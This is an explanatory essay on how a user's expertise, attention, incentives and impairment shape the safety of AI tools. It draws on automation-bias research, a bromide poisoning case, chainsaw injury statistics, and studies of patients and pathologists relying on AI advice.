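# How a User's Expertise, Attention, Incentives and Impairment Affect the Safety of AI Tools

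## Why the user is part of an AI tool's safety

The safety of an AI tool depends on its user as well as its design. Chatbots, medical decision aids, coding agents (programs that write and run software with little supervision) and partly automated cars all make mistakes, and many of those mistakes do harm only if the user fails to notice them. Researchers were studying this problem long before modern AI, mostly in aviation and industrial process control. Much of their work examines what users know, how attentive they are, what they gain or lose by checking, and whether they are fit to judge.

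A medical case shows how much the safety of an answer can depend on who reads it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He read on the chatbot ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and for three months he used sodium bromide he got online instead of table salt. He then came to an emergency department, afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him, and began to hallucinate. He stayed in hospital for three weeks. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. When his doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer also included bromide. They noticed that it carried no specific health warning and that the chatbot had not asked why they wanted to know.

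The comparison is loose because the doctors were investigating a poisoning and knew what to look for, nobody recovered the man's chat log, and the version he used (ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0) is long out of date. But the doctors thought the suggestion was probably meant for another purpose, such as cleaning, and a reader who knows that bromide is toxic can limit it to that purpose. The man had studied nutrition at college, which inspired his experiment but did not make him aware of the danger.

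Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people's abilities and limits affect the safety of the systems they use. In the official definition that the International Ergonomics Association adopted in August 2000, reproduced in FEES's *What is ergonomics?*, the field's aim is an "understanding of interactions among humans and other elements of a system". The person is thus one element of the system. Specialists try to fit tasks and products to people's needs and limitations, whereas an untrained designer might expect people to adapt.

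Four conditions of the user recur in the research: expertise, attention, incentives and impairment. Expertise includes domain expertise, which is knowledge of a subject such as medicine or law, and tool expertise, which is knowledge of how a particular AI tool behaves and where it fails. A person can have either kind without the other. A toxicologist who has never used a chatbot, for example, has only domain expertise. Attention is how closely the user follows what the tool does. Incentives are what the user stands to gain or lose by checking whether an output is right, including the time and effort that checking takes. Impairment is a temporary or lasting state, such as sleep loss, intoxication or acute mental illness, that reduces a person's ability to judge or act. All four also matter for other tools, such as chainsaws. Most of them can change within a day, so a person who uses a tool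 safely in the morning may use it dangerously that night.

### The vocabulary of reliance

Much of the vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. They defined misuse as relying on automation too much, disuse as neglecting it, and abuse as designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. They held that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so they did not blame the operator alone.

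They traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm detects every fault but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one. Over 1,000 hours it will sound about 11 times, and about 10 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns from experience to ignore the alarm will also ignore it when there is a real fault.

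Overreliance is accepting an AI tool's output or action when it is wrong and the user could have found that out. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. These terms are clearer than "misuse", which in AI policy now usually means using a tool for a bad purpose. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each from older technology. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

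Lee and See also separated trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Lee and See considered trust good when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They added that trust can be more or less specific. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally on spelling and on drug doses may be right about its average quality and still come to harm.

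Automation bias means giving a machine's advice more weight than the other available evidence justifies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system (not an AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. People accepted the software's figures even though this meant believing hundreds of managers were thieves.

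Complacency means monitoring a tool less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system and reported that he had missed his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He presumably knew more about the product than most drivers. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey observed that researchers had long treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, and proposed a single account of both based on attention.

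Overreliance produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both with a simulated decision aid in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients each. Each patient's list of medicines contained one drug that would harm the patient, and the students could look up any drug in a reference built into the software. In a third of the cases the software gave no alerts, in a third it correctly flagged the harmful drug, and in a third it missed that drug and flagged a safe one.

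With no alerts, the students missed the harmful drug in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut this to 8%, and faulty alerts raised it to 78%. The students also left out a safe drug in 64% of the cases where the software wrongly flagged it, compared with 7% without alerts. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the reference. Each faulty case combined a missing alert with a false one, so some students may have stopped looking because they thought they had already found the error. This would make the effect of a missing alert look larger than it is.

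There is less evidence on newer AI tools, but it supports the same conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions toward those it suggested.

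The remedies Bengio and colleagues list include giving users accurate expectations of a tool, making them slow down and deliberate, and running "reliance drills" that test whether employees notice errors. How well these work depends heavily on the setting. People often delegate to AI to save effort, so a remedy that restores the effort works against their reason for using the tool. Researchers also have little access to records of how people use chatbots in practice, and few studies follow users for long. Fluent, confident prose could plausibly make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

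### Is safety a property of the model?

If the same output can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another, it is unclear what it means to call an AI model safe. The model is the trained program at the core of a tool, separate from the app around it and the setting in which people use it. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, no one can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context.

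Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is near and a request to open a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which is never shown to the model. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. More training cannot solve this, because the request does not contain the information that distinguishes it from a harmless one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked sites. They make an exception for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children.

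This argument applies only partly to careless users. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about misuse, and they explicitly set aside overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they thought studying models does make sense. A wrong drug dose is wrong no matter who reads it, and a developer can measure how often a model produces one. But the developer can't measure how often readers will act on a wrong dose by studying the model alone.

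Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepted several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejected their general claim. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and say that work on models is not useless, so the disagreement is mainly about how common the exceptions are. The bromide case supports O'Keefe's view. If a model warned everyone who asked about replacing chloride that bromide is poisonous, it would protect careful and careless readers alike and barely inconvenience anyone asking about cleaning products.

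Older branches of engineering mostly judge safety in context. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it must limit its force, because frail people may move unpredictably near it. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Car safety standards allow engineers to assess a component apart from its use, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because carmakers can install the same motor in so many ways, and a chatbot has far more uses than a motor. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of AI incidents by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that harm had so far been only weakly related to model capability, and that policies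 aimed only at models could miss failures of human oversight.

The dispute affects who is responsible for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if safety were a property of the model, a developer would be liable only when the model's safety guarantees failed. If safety depends on context, that rule no longer works. They do not conclude that users should carry the burden. They think developers owe society part of the cost of bad uses of AI because developers profit from good ones, but they see no legal way to enforce this. O'Keefe's position implies that the developer is responsible for faults it could best have prevented in the model, while the deploying company or the user is responsible for faults they were better placed to prevent.

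Companies themselves hold users responsible for safety while accepting some of the responsibility. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of use, under which customers are not to treat ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", and said that the company also tries to train its products to send people to professionals.

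Terms of use may not settle who is responsible when people misuse an AI tool. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University notes that carmakers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even abuse that a contract forbids, and that people asking a chatbot for diet advice are at least as easy to foresee. The US road safety agency has taken a similar view of partly automated cars. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found that foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes involving Autopilot, and that the system's design did too little to keep drivers engaged.

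### A worked example: 500 tasks

The number of errors that get past the user is the number of tasks, times the tool's error rate, times the share of errors the user misses. Suppose a tool with a 2% error rate performs 500 tasks. It makes 10 errors, and a user who catches 60% of them misses 4. A tool with a 1% error rate makes only 5 errors, but if the user has come to trust it and catches only 10% of them, 4.5 get through on average, slightly more than before.

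The figures are invented, and the result depends on how far the user relaxes:

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 500 tasks | Share the user catches | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 1% | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| 1% | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| 1% | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| 1% | 5 | 10% | 4.5 |

The better tool reduces the number of missed errors as long as the user still catches more than 20% of them. It could increase that number here only because the user was catching more than half of the first tool's errors. Someone who caught 40% of those errors would miss 6, but would miss at most 5 with the second tool, even without checking, because it makes only 5. Larger improvements are safer still. At an error rate of 0.2%, the tool makes one error in 500 tasks, so even a user who stopped checking would miss only that one, down from four with the first tool.

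The calculation assumes a fixed number of tasks, but people may give a better tool more of them. If a user gives it 1,000 tasks and catches 40% of its errors, 6 errors get through, even though the risk per task has fallen.

Counting missed errors treats them all as equal, so the third factor is severity. Suppose the first tool's user misses 4 errors that cost $100 each to fix, for a total of $400. The user of the better tool, who catches 40%, misses only 3. But if that user has begun to trust the tool with more important work, where each missed error costs $200, the total rises to $600. Severity also changes what counts as careful checking. A doctor who catches only one of a tool's five errors has still done the important part of the job if that one was a fatal dose and the other four were misspellings.

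## The chainsaw comparison

Several writers have compared AI tools to chainsaws, which can save a skilled person hours of work but maim an unskilled one. The comparison implies that much of the danger comes from the user. Safety agencies have counted chainsaw injuries for decades, so there is some evidence on how much of the danger of chainsaws comes from their users.

The best-known hazard is kickback. A chainsaw's chain runs around a flat metal guide bar. If the moving chain touches a log or twig at the tip of the bar, the saw can jump up and back toward the operator, sometimes too fast to control. In *Commission Approves Mandatory Approach Toward Reducing Chain Saw Injuries From Kickback* (1980), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) said kickback caused about 24,000 of the 105,000 chainsaw injuries that needed medical care in 1979. In the late 1970s, the CPSC knew of 30 chainsaw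 deaths since 1973, most from a severed blood vessel in the neck.

A chain brake protects anyone who holds the saw by stopping the chain. *Chainsaw safety* describes it as a band inside the saw that the operator can apply by hand and that also applies itself during kickback. Protective trousers or chaps help only people who wear them. Their cut-resistant layer limits the injury if the chain touches a leg. Penn State Extension's *The Dangers of Using Chainsaws* (2024) recommends them along with a helmet, gloves and steel-toed boots.

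British law requires people who use chainsaws at work to have training for the type of work they do and to wear protective clothing, according to *Working with chainsaws*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Changes to the training and assessment of chainsaw operators* lists separate, narrow qualifications for felling trees up to 380 millimetres thick, cutting up windblown trees and using a saw from a raised platform. It also cites a recommendation that occasional users take refresher training every two to three years, and full-time users every five. US employers must train loggers before their first assignment, supervise them closely until they can work safely, and hold a safety meeting at least monthly, according to *Logging eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency OSHA.

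Amateurs face far fewer rules. A UK homeowner needs no certificate to cut down a tree in the garden, according to the trades website MyJobQuote's guide to chainsaw certification. However, Hire Association Europe's *Chainsaw Hire Procedure* (2017) advises hire shops not to give do-it-yourself customers a saw with a guide bar longer than 13 inches, and to send anyone who wants to fell a tree taller than about 4 metres to a professional. It also says staff should use a switched-off saw to show the customer which movements cause kickback. The association reasons that people at work have a legal duty to take responsibility for their own actions and amateurs don't, so the supplier has to do more.

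Michael and Gorucu (2025), in *Occupational and Nonoccupational Chainsaw Injuries in the United States*, estimated that US emergency departments treated 127,944 people for chainsaw injuries outside work from 2018 to 2022, or about 70 a day. Almost 15% of them were hospitalized or transferred to another facility. For the same years, they found only 202 non-fatal and 57 fatal injuries at work in government records. Those records mostly cover severe injuries, and nobody knows how many hours each group spent cutting, so the difference does not show that training made the professionals safer. Michael and Gorucu acknowledge that they cannot compare the two groups' risks.

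The researchers inferred that amateurs wear less leg protection, since 42% of injuries outside work were to the legs and feet, compared with about 30% at work. But the work figure includes deaths, mostly from falling trees and branches. Among non-fatal injuries at work, the share was 39%, so most of the difference disappears.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

The argument from chainsaws to AI has two premises and a conclusion:

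1. A chainsaw's danger depends heavily on the operator's skill, attention, haste and sobriety.
2. AI tools also multiply the effect of a user's mistakes, and they are easy to start using.
3. AI tools therefore call for similar caution and training.

HSE reports that most of the fatal and major chainsaw injuries it investigated involved operators who took shortcuts, usually to save time. This suggests that haste is dangerous, but the investigations leave out shortcuts that didn't lead to injury. We lack the ideal evidence, which would be injury rates per hour of use for trained and untrained operators, and for the same operators when rested and tired, or sober and drunk.

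The evidence on alcohol is better, though it is not specific to chainsaws. In *Alcohol and risk of admission to hospital*, Thornley, Kool and colleagues (2011) interviewed 356 adults in New Zealand who had been admitted to hospital after cutting or piercing themselves at home. About 29% had been hurt by powered tools or machinery. The researchers asked what each person had drunk in the six hours before the injury, and in the same six hours a day and a week earlier. After four or more drinks, the odds of injury were 8.7 times as high as after none (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 24.3). After one to three drinks, they were 1.8 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not ask whether people were using cutting tools on the comparison days, so if people tend to drink on the days they do repairs, the true effect is smaller.

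The effect of skill is harder to assess. The CPSC noted in 1980 that kickback injured experienced users as well as occasional ones. *Evaluating the impact of an intervention*, an eight-year study of safety videos for loggers in West Virginia, found no significant fall in the total injury rate, or in injuries from falling objects, which the videos had emphasised. Medical and compensation costs fell, but the researchers could not tell whether the videos caused the modest improvements. Watching a video is also much less demanding than the supervised practice that professional standards require.

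New equipment had a clearer effect in the same state. *Changes in logging injury rates associated with use of feller-bunchers* (Bell, 2002) covers 11 companies that bought feller-bunchers, vehicles that grip and cut a tree while the operator sits in an enclosed cab. Their injury claims fell from 19.4 to 5.2 per 100 workers a year, while claims in the rest of the state's logging industry rose slightly. The companies were small and may have made other changes at the same time, and the machines cannot work on very steep ground. But most of the loggers' injuries had been caused by being hit by something, and a cab protects against that even when the operator isn't looking.

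Testing the premise about AI requires a different comparison, between people who use a tool and people who do the same task without it. This evidence exists for one kind of decision aid. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed more harmful drugs with faulty alerts than with no alerts. A coding agent could also multiply mistakes by repeating them many times. If an office worker misunderstands a tax rule and fills in forms by hand, a colleague might notice after five forms, but an agent given the same misunderstanding could spoil 5,000 forms in an afternoon. AI tools are clearly easy to start using, since anyone who can type a question can use a chatbot.

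Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if training reduces the harm at least as much as changing the tool would. The West Virginia studies are a reason not to assume this. Only research on AI users can show whether it is true for them.

### How writers have used the comparison

In *Large Chainsaw Model*, Scott Smitelli writes that he would not trust 90% of people to operate a chainsaw safely. He thinks most adults are intelligent enough to learn with training and some supervised practice, but have never had a reason to. In his view, AI companies are "handing out chainsaws to unqualified and inexperienced people", most of whom don't need that much power, and he blames the companies entirely.

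Smitelli also points out that a chainsaw, unlike an AI tool, "tends to growl before it bites." The operator can usually hear or feel that the chain is dull or that the wood is pinching the bar, whereas an AI tool produces a bad answer as smoothly as a good one. Smitelli allows that kickback may be an exception, but it is a large one, since it caused nearly a quarter of the chainsaw injuries in the CPSC's figures for 1979. In their lack of warning, the most dangerous moments with a chainsaw are therefore more like AI than he suggests.

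Another essay, *The Chainsaw and the Prompt*, goes further and treats lack of feedback as common to both tools. It describes two invented beginners. Tom picks up a chainsaw before he has learned to use a hand saw, and the cut drifts because he can't feel what the blade is doing. Daniel publishes a report that a chatbot wrote for him, and a false assumption in it goes unnoticed until a reader asks a question. The essay concludes that both tools remove the resistance from which a person learns the work. This claim is about domain expertise (knowledge of carpentry or argument), which a course on operating the tool would not teach.

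Karen Smiley, who is more optimistic about guidance, proposes in *We Use AI and AI Uses Us* that ethical guidelines can do for AI what tool selection and maintenance guides, protective equipment and safety training do for power tools. The comparison with guides and training is fair, but the one with protective equipment is doubtful. Chaps limit an injury after the operator has made a mistake. A guideline to check an AI tool's answers does nothing for someone who forgets to check, so it is closer to the warnings in a chainsaw's manual.

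### Objections and replies

Smitelli's point about warning signs leads to the objection that people learn to be careful with a chainsaw partly because mistakes have immediate results, while an AI tool's error may stay hidden for months. But chainsaws also do harm that operators don't notice at the time. Michael and Gorucu mention noise that often exceeds 100 decibels and can damage hearing, and vibration that can cause lasting numbness in the hands. Ear defenders reduce the noise whether or not the operator notices any damage. The equivalent for AI would be a check that takes place every time, such as a pharmacist's review of each prescription, not only when the user suspects an error.

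The harm may also fall on someone other than the user. Chainsaws can kill bystanders, as Smiley says, but the operator is usually in danger too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. Penn State Extension tells operators to keep other people further away than the height of the tree. A doctor who relies on a decision aid can't protect the patient by keeping them at a distance, because the patient bears the risk wherever the doctor is. Personal risk doesn't guarantee care, though, if HSE is right that operators take dangerous shortcuts to save a little time.

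A general licence for chatbots would be hard to design because, unlike a chainsaw, a chatbot has thousands of uses, and no course could cover everything from recipes to contracts. The chainsaw rules offer a partial answer because they require different qualifications for different tasks. A person qualified to cut logs on the ground is not automatically qualified to use a saw from a raised platform. Rules for AI could likewise cover prescribing or legal work and leave out recipes. They would still not cover amateurs who ask a chatbot for medical advice at home, just as the certificates for chainsaw work don't apply to homeowners.

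The comparison is weakest for AI that acts by itself. Most chainsaws stop cutting when the operator releases the trigger, but a coding agent may keep working after its user leaves. In *Power Tools and the Assembly Line*, from the newsletter Teaching Upside Down, a professor and hobby woodworker compares chatbots to power tools but agents to an assembly line, because agents are meant to work without human involvement for long stretches. Supervising an agent requires skills that operating a saw does not teach, such as deciding in advance what the agent may do and when it must stop.

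Unlike a chainsaw, a chatbot can change the judgement its user needs to evaluate its answers. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that people's opinions moved toward those a chatbot suggested as they wrote. The closest equivalent in a chainsaw is the carbon monoxide in a petrol saw's exhaust, which Penn State Extension warns can make operators dizzy and tired, but it doesn't persuade them to make a particular cut. Advice to "use your judgement" is therefore less reliable for chatbots than for saws, and it helps to consult a person or source outside the conversation.

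Most uses of AI are harmless, and requiring chainsaw precautions for a birthday poem would waste time. But rare harms add up when use is very common. Suppose one chatbot answer in a million led to a serious injury. A chatbot that gave 100 million answers a day would then cause 100 such injuries daily, while US emergency departments treat about 70 people a day for chainsaw injuries outside work. The chatbot figures are invented, but they show how the average answer could need no caution even when the total harm is large. A compulsory course would then be inefficient, since nearly everyone who took it would have been in no danger.

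### Who gets the blame

Companies can use the comparison to shift blame to their customers. *The Chainsaw and the Prompt* comes close to this when it says the chainsaw "wasn't the problem. It never is." Similarly, many representatives of the table saw industry told the CPSC that education campaigns were the best way to prevent injuries, but its staff found that severe injuries continued despite the industry's efforts to educate users.

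The history of the chain brake shows the flaw in this reasoning. In 1980, according to the CPSC, most US manufacturers fitted chain brakes as standard on saws for Canada and Western Europe but generally sold them to Americans as an optional extra. An operator in Ohio could therefore make the same mistake as one in Ontario and suffer a worse injury. The Ohio operator would have been careless, but the manufacturer could have prevented much of the harm.

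A few years later the industry agreed to a voluntary standard, described in the CPSC's *Chain Saw Kickback Significantly Reduced*. It required every petrol saw in the sizes consumers usually buy to have a front hand guard and at least two features that reduce kickback, such as a chain brake or a low-kickback chain. The CPSC expected the features to add almost nothing to the average price and to cut kickback injuries by 70 to 80%. Chainsaw injuries of all kinds seen in US emergency departments fell from 53,000 in 1979 to an average of about 25,600 a year in 2018–2022. However, the later figure excludes injuries at work, and better clothing or less cutting could also explain part of the fall.

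A chain brake is a built-in safeguard, so it works whether or not the user is careful. It protects both skilled operators who have a momentary lapse and operators who are habitually careless. US rules for professional logging require one on every saw, according to Clemson University, even though they also require training. The chainsaw comparison is therefore a reason to expect more of manufacturers as well as users.

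Some safeguards fail, and others are not widely adopted. ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule* describes a brake that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin, which can turn a severe injury into a minor cut. Cost and patents had limited its use. The CPSC estimated that requiring such technology would prevent or lessen more than 49,000 injuries a year, but the government abandoned the rule. An earlier voluntary standard had required a new type of blade guard, which users can remove, and table saw injuries did not fall between 2010 and 2018.

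Built-in safeguards also work only against dangers that designers can anticipate. A chain brake cannot stop a falling tree, and trees, branches and logs caused two-thirds of the workplace deaths that Michael and Gorucu counted. An AI developer can make an agent ask for confirmation before deleting a database, but can't easily guard against a user who asks for the wrong thing.

### Cars, medicines and autopilots

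Cars are a better comparison than chainsaws when the harm falls on others. A careless driver can kill a stranger, so governments license drivers, require insurance in most places and punish drunk driving even when nobody gets hurt. They also set vehicle standards for things like seat belts and brakes. But a driver usually sees a mistake within seconds, and a driving test covers far fewer skills than people would need for everything they do with a chatbot.

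Prescription medicines, like chatbot advice, can cause delayed harm, and the harm can depend on the person. A dose that is safe for one patient may injure another who has kidney disease or takes a second drug, and some medicines impair judgement. Regulators therefore require trials before a medicine goes on sale and collect reports of side effects afterwards, and a doctor or pharmacist stands between the manufacturer and the patient. A chatbot usually has no such intermediary. It is also less stable than a pill, because its answers vary with the wording of a question and its developer can replace the model overnight.

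Aircraft autopilots are the closest match for coding agents and partly automated cars, because the person watches while the machine acts. A chainsaw operator is busy the whole time, but a pilot may have little to do for hours and then have to take over at once. Airline pilots prepare for this in simulators, take regular tests and usually fly with a second pilot. Someone who leaves a coding agent running overnight may have no preparation and may be asleep when it makes its first mistake.

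## Whose expertise catches an AI's mistakes

To catch an AI tool's mistakes, a user needs expertise in the subject, expertise with the tool, or enough awareness of their own limits to ask someone with the expertise they lack. This awareness is separate from expertise, since people can know a great deal about medicine or chatbots and still misjudge which answers they can check.

A senior doctor might ask a chatbot how to report income from a flat she rents out. The answer is clear and well organised, but it is wrong because it relies on a tax rule that parliament repealed two years ago. She would immediately spot an outdated medical guideline, but she doesn't know enough tax law to check this answer. She is no more likely to catch the mistake than any other taxpayer, and she may be less likely to if years of judging technical advice correctly have made her quick to trust her first impression.

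Suppose a programmer who uses chatbots all day asks one whether a new prescription is safe to take with his other medicines. He knows that a chatbot can invent sources and that its answer can change with the wording, so he asks twice and opens the pages it cites. But he doesn't mention that he takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy that weakens many medicines, because he doesn't think of it as a drug. The chatbot may correctly answer the question he asked, and none of his checks will reveal what he left out.

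Knowing their limits would protect both of them. The doctor would call an accountant, and the programmer would call a pharmacist, who would ask about herbal remedies. But people often need some knowledge of a subject to see how little they know about it. The man who poisoned himself with bromide did not see the danger even though he had studied nutrition.

### Patients who consult chatbots

A large randomised experiment shows how hard it is to get good medical advice from a chatbot without knowing which details matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (Large language models, or LLMs, are the programs behind chatbots.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at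 home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Each participant read one or two scenarios as though they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

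Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

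Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Answers that named more conditions therefore had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 on average. But the scoring does not easily explain why the chatbot users did worse than the controls, whose answers the researchers scored in the same way.

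Many conversations went wrong at the start because users left out important facts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with a gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

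In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, because a sudden start is a warning sign of this kind of bleeding.

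Other conversations failed after the model had given useful advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Their answers contained a relevant condition at most about half as often as the models' messages did. Two users seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

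The models also made mistakes that had little to do with the user. One recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some users handled such errors well. In a scenario about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

Tool expertise would have prevented some of these failures. A participant who knew that the model needed complete information could have given it every detail in the scenario. But real patients have no written scenario, so they must decide which sensations are worth mentioning. This takes domain expertise, unless the chatbot asks the right questions, as a doctor would.

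Standard tests of the models would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

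The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms, and a frightened patient might behave differently. The three models date from 2024, and developers have since released far stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether people using them would get better results. The 2024 models already had most of the knowledge needed to name the conditions, so higher test scores alone are weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Chatbots that ask better questions could help more. For example, a model that always asked how a severe headache began would remove one cause of failure even if its users learned nothing.

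### Experts who follow wrong advice

People who know the subject also accept wrong advice, though less often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. All but three were qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. For each of 20 tissue images, they estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells, which helps laboratories judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI aid that showed its own estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The aid was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

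The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level that one type of DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched sides to agree with the AI. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, or about 7% of the 560, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Even so, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

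The 7% figure is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so wrong advice must have misled people in more than 7% of the cases where it was given. But people's estimates vary from one day to the next, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches and some of the improvement in accuracy might have happened without the AI's advice.

The countdown did not make harmful switches more common. There were 19 among the 280 estimates with a countdown and 19 among the 280 without one. It may have made them worse, since the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could be due to chance. There is better evidence that people under time pressure leaned more on the AI. The researchers measured this with the formula:

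reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Here "first" is the expert's estimate without help, "AI" is the tool's estimate, and "final" is the expert's estimate after seeing it. If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the reliance score is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Keeping the first estimate would give 0, and adopting the AI's would give 1. The formula is flawed because it ignores the direction of the change. A pathologist who moved away from the AI's estimate, from 20% to 10%, would still score 0.25. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a timer on each image poorly imitates a long day with too many samples.

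Wrong advice had a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the X-rays correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. The very experienced radiologists were therefore more than twice as likely as the inexperienced to be right despite a wrong suggestion, but they still misjudged more than half of those X-rays.

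### When experience helps

More experienced pathologists also relied less on AI. Rosbach and colleagues divided the pathologists into four groups, from less than 5 years of experience to more than 15, and the reliance score fell by about 0.06 with each step up. That is a total difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups, although the least experienced group had only two people. Lower reliance is not always better, because an expert who ignored every suggestion would score 0 even if the AI were always right.

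Some experts ignore good advice. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists did either way. They also cite a study in which doctors who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors who did not, and the model alone did better than both groups.

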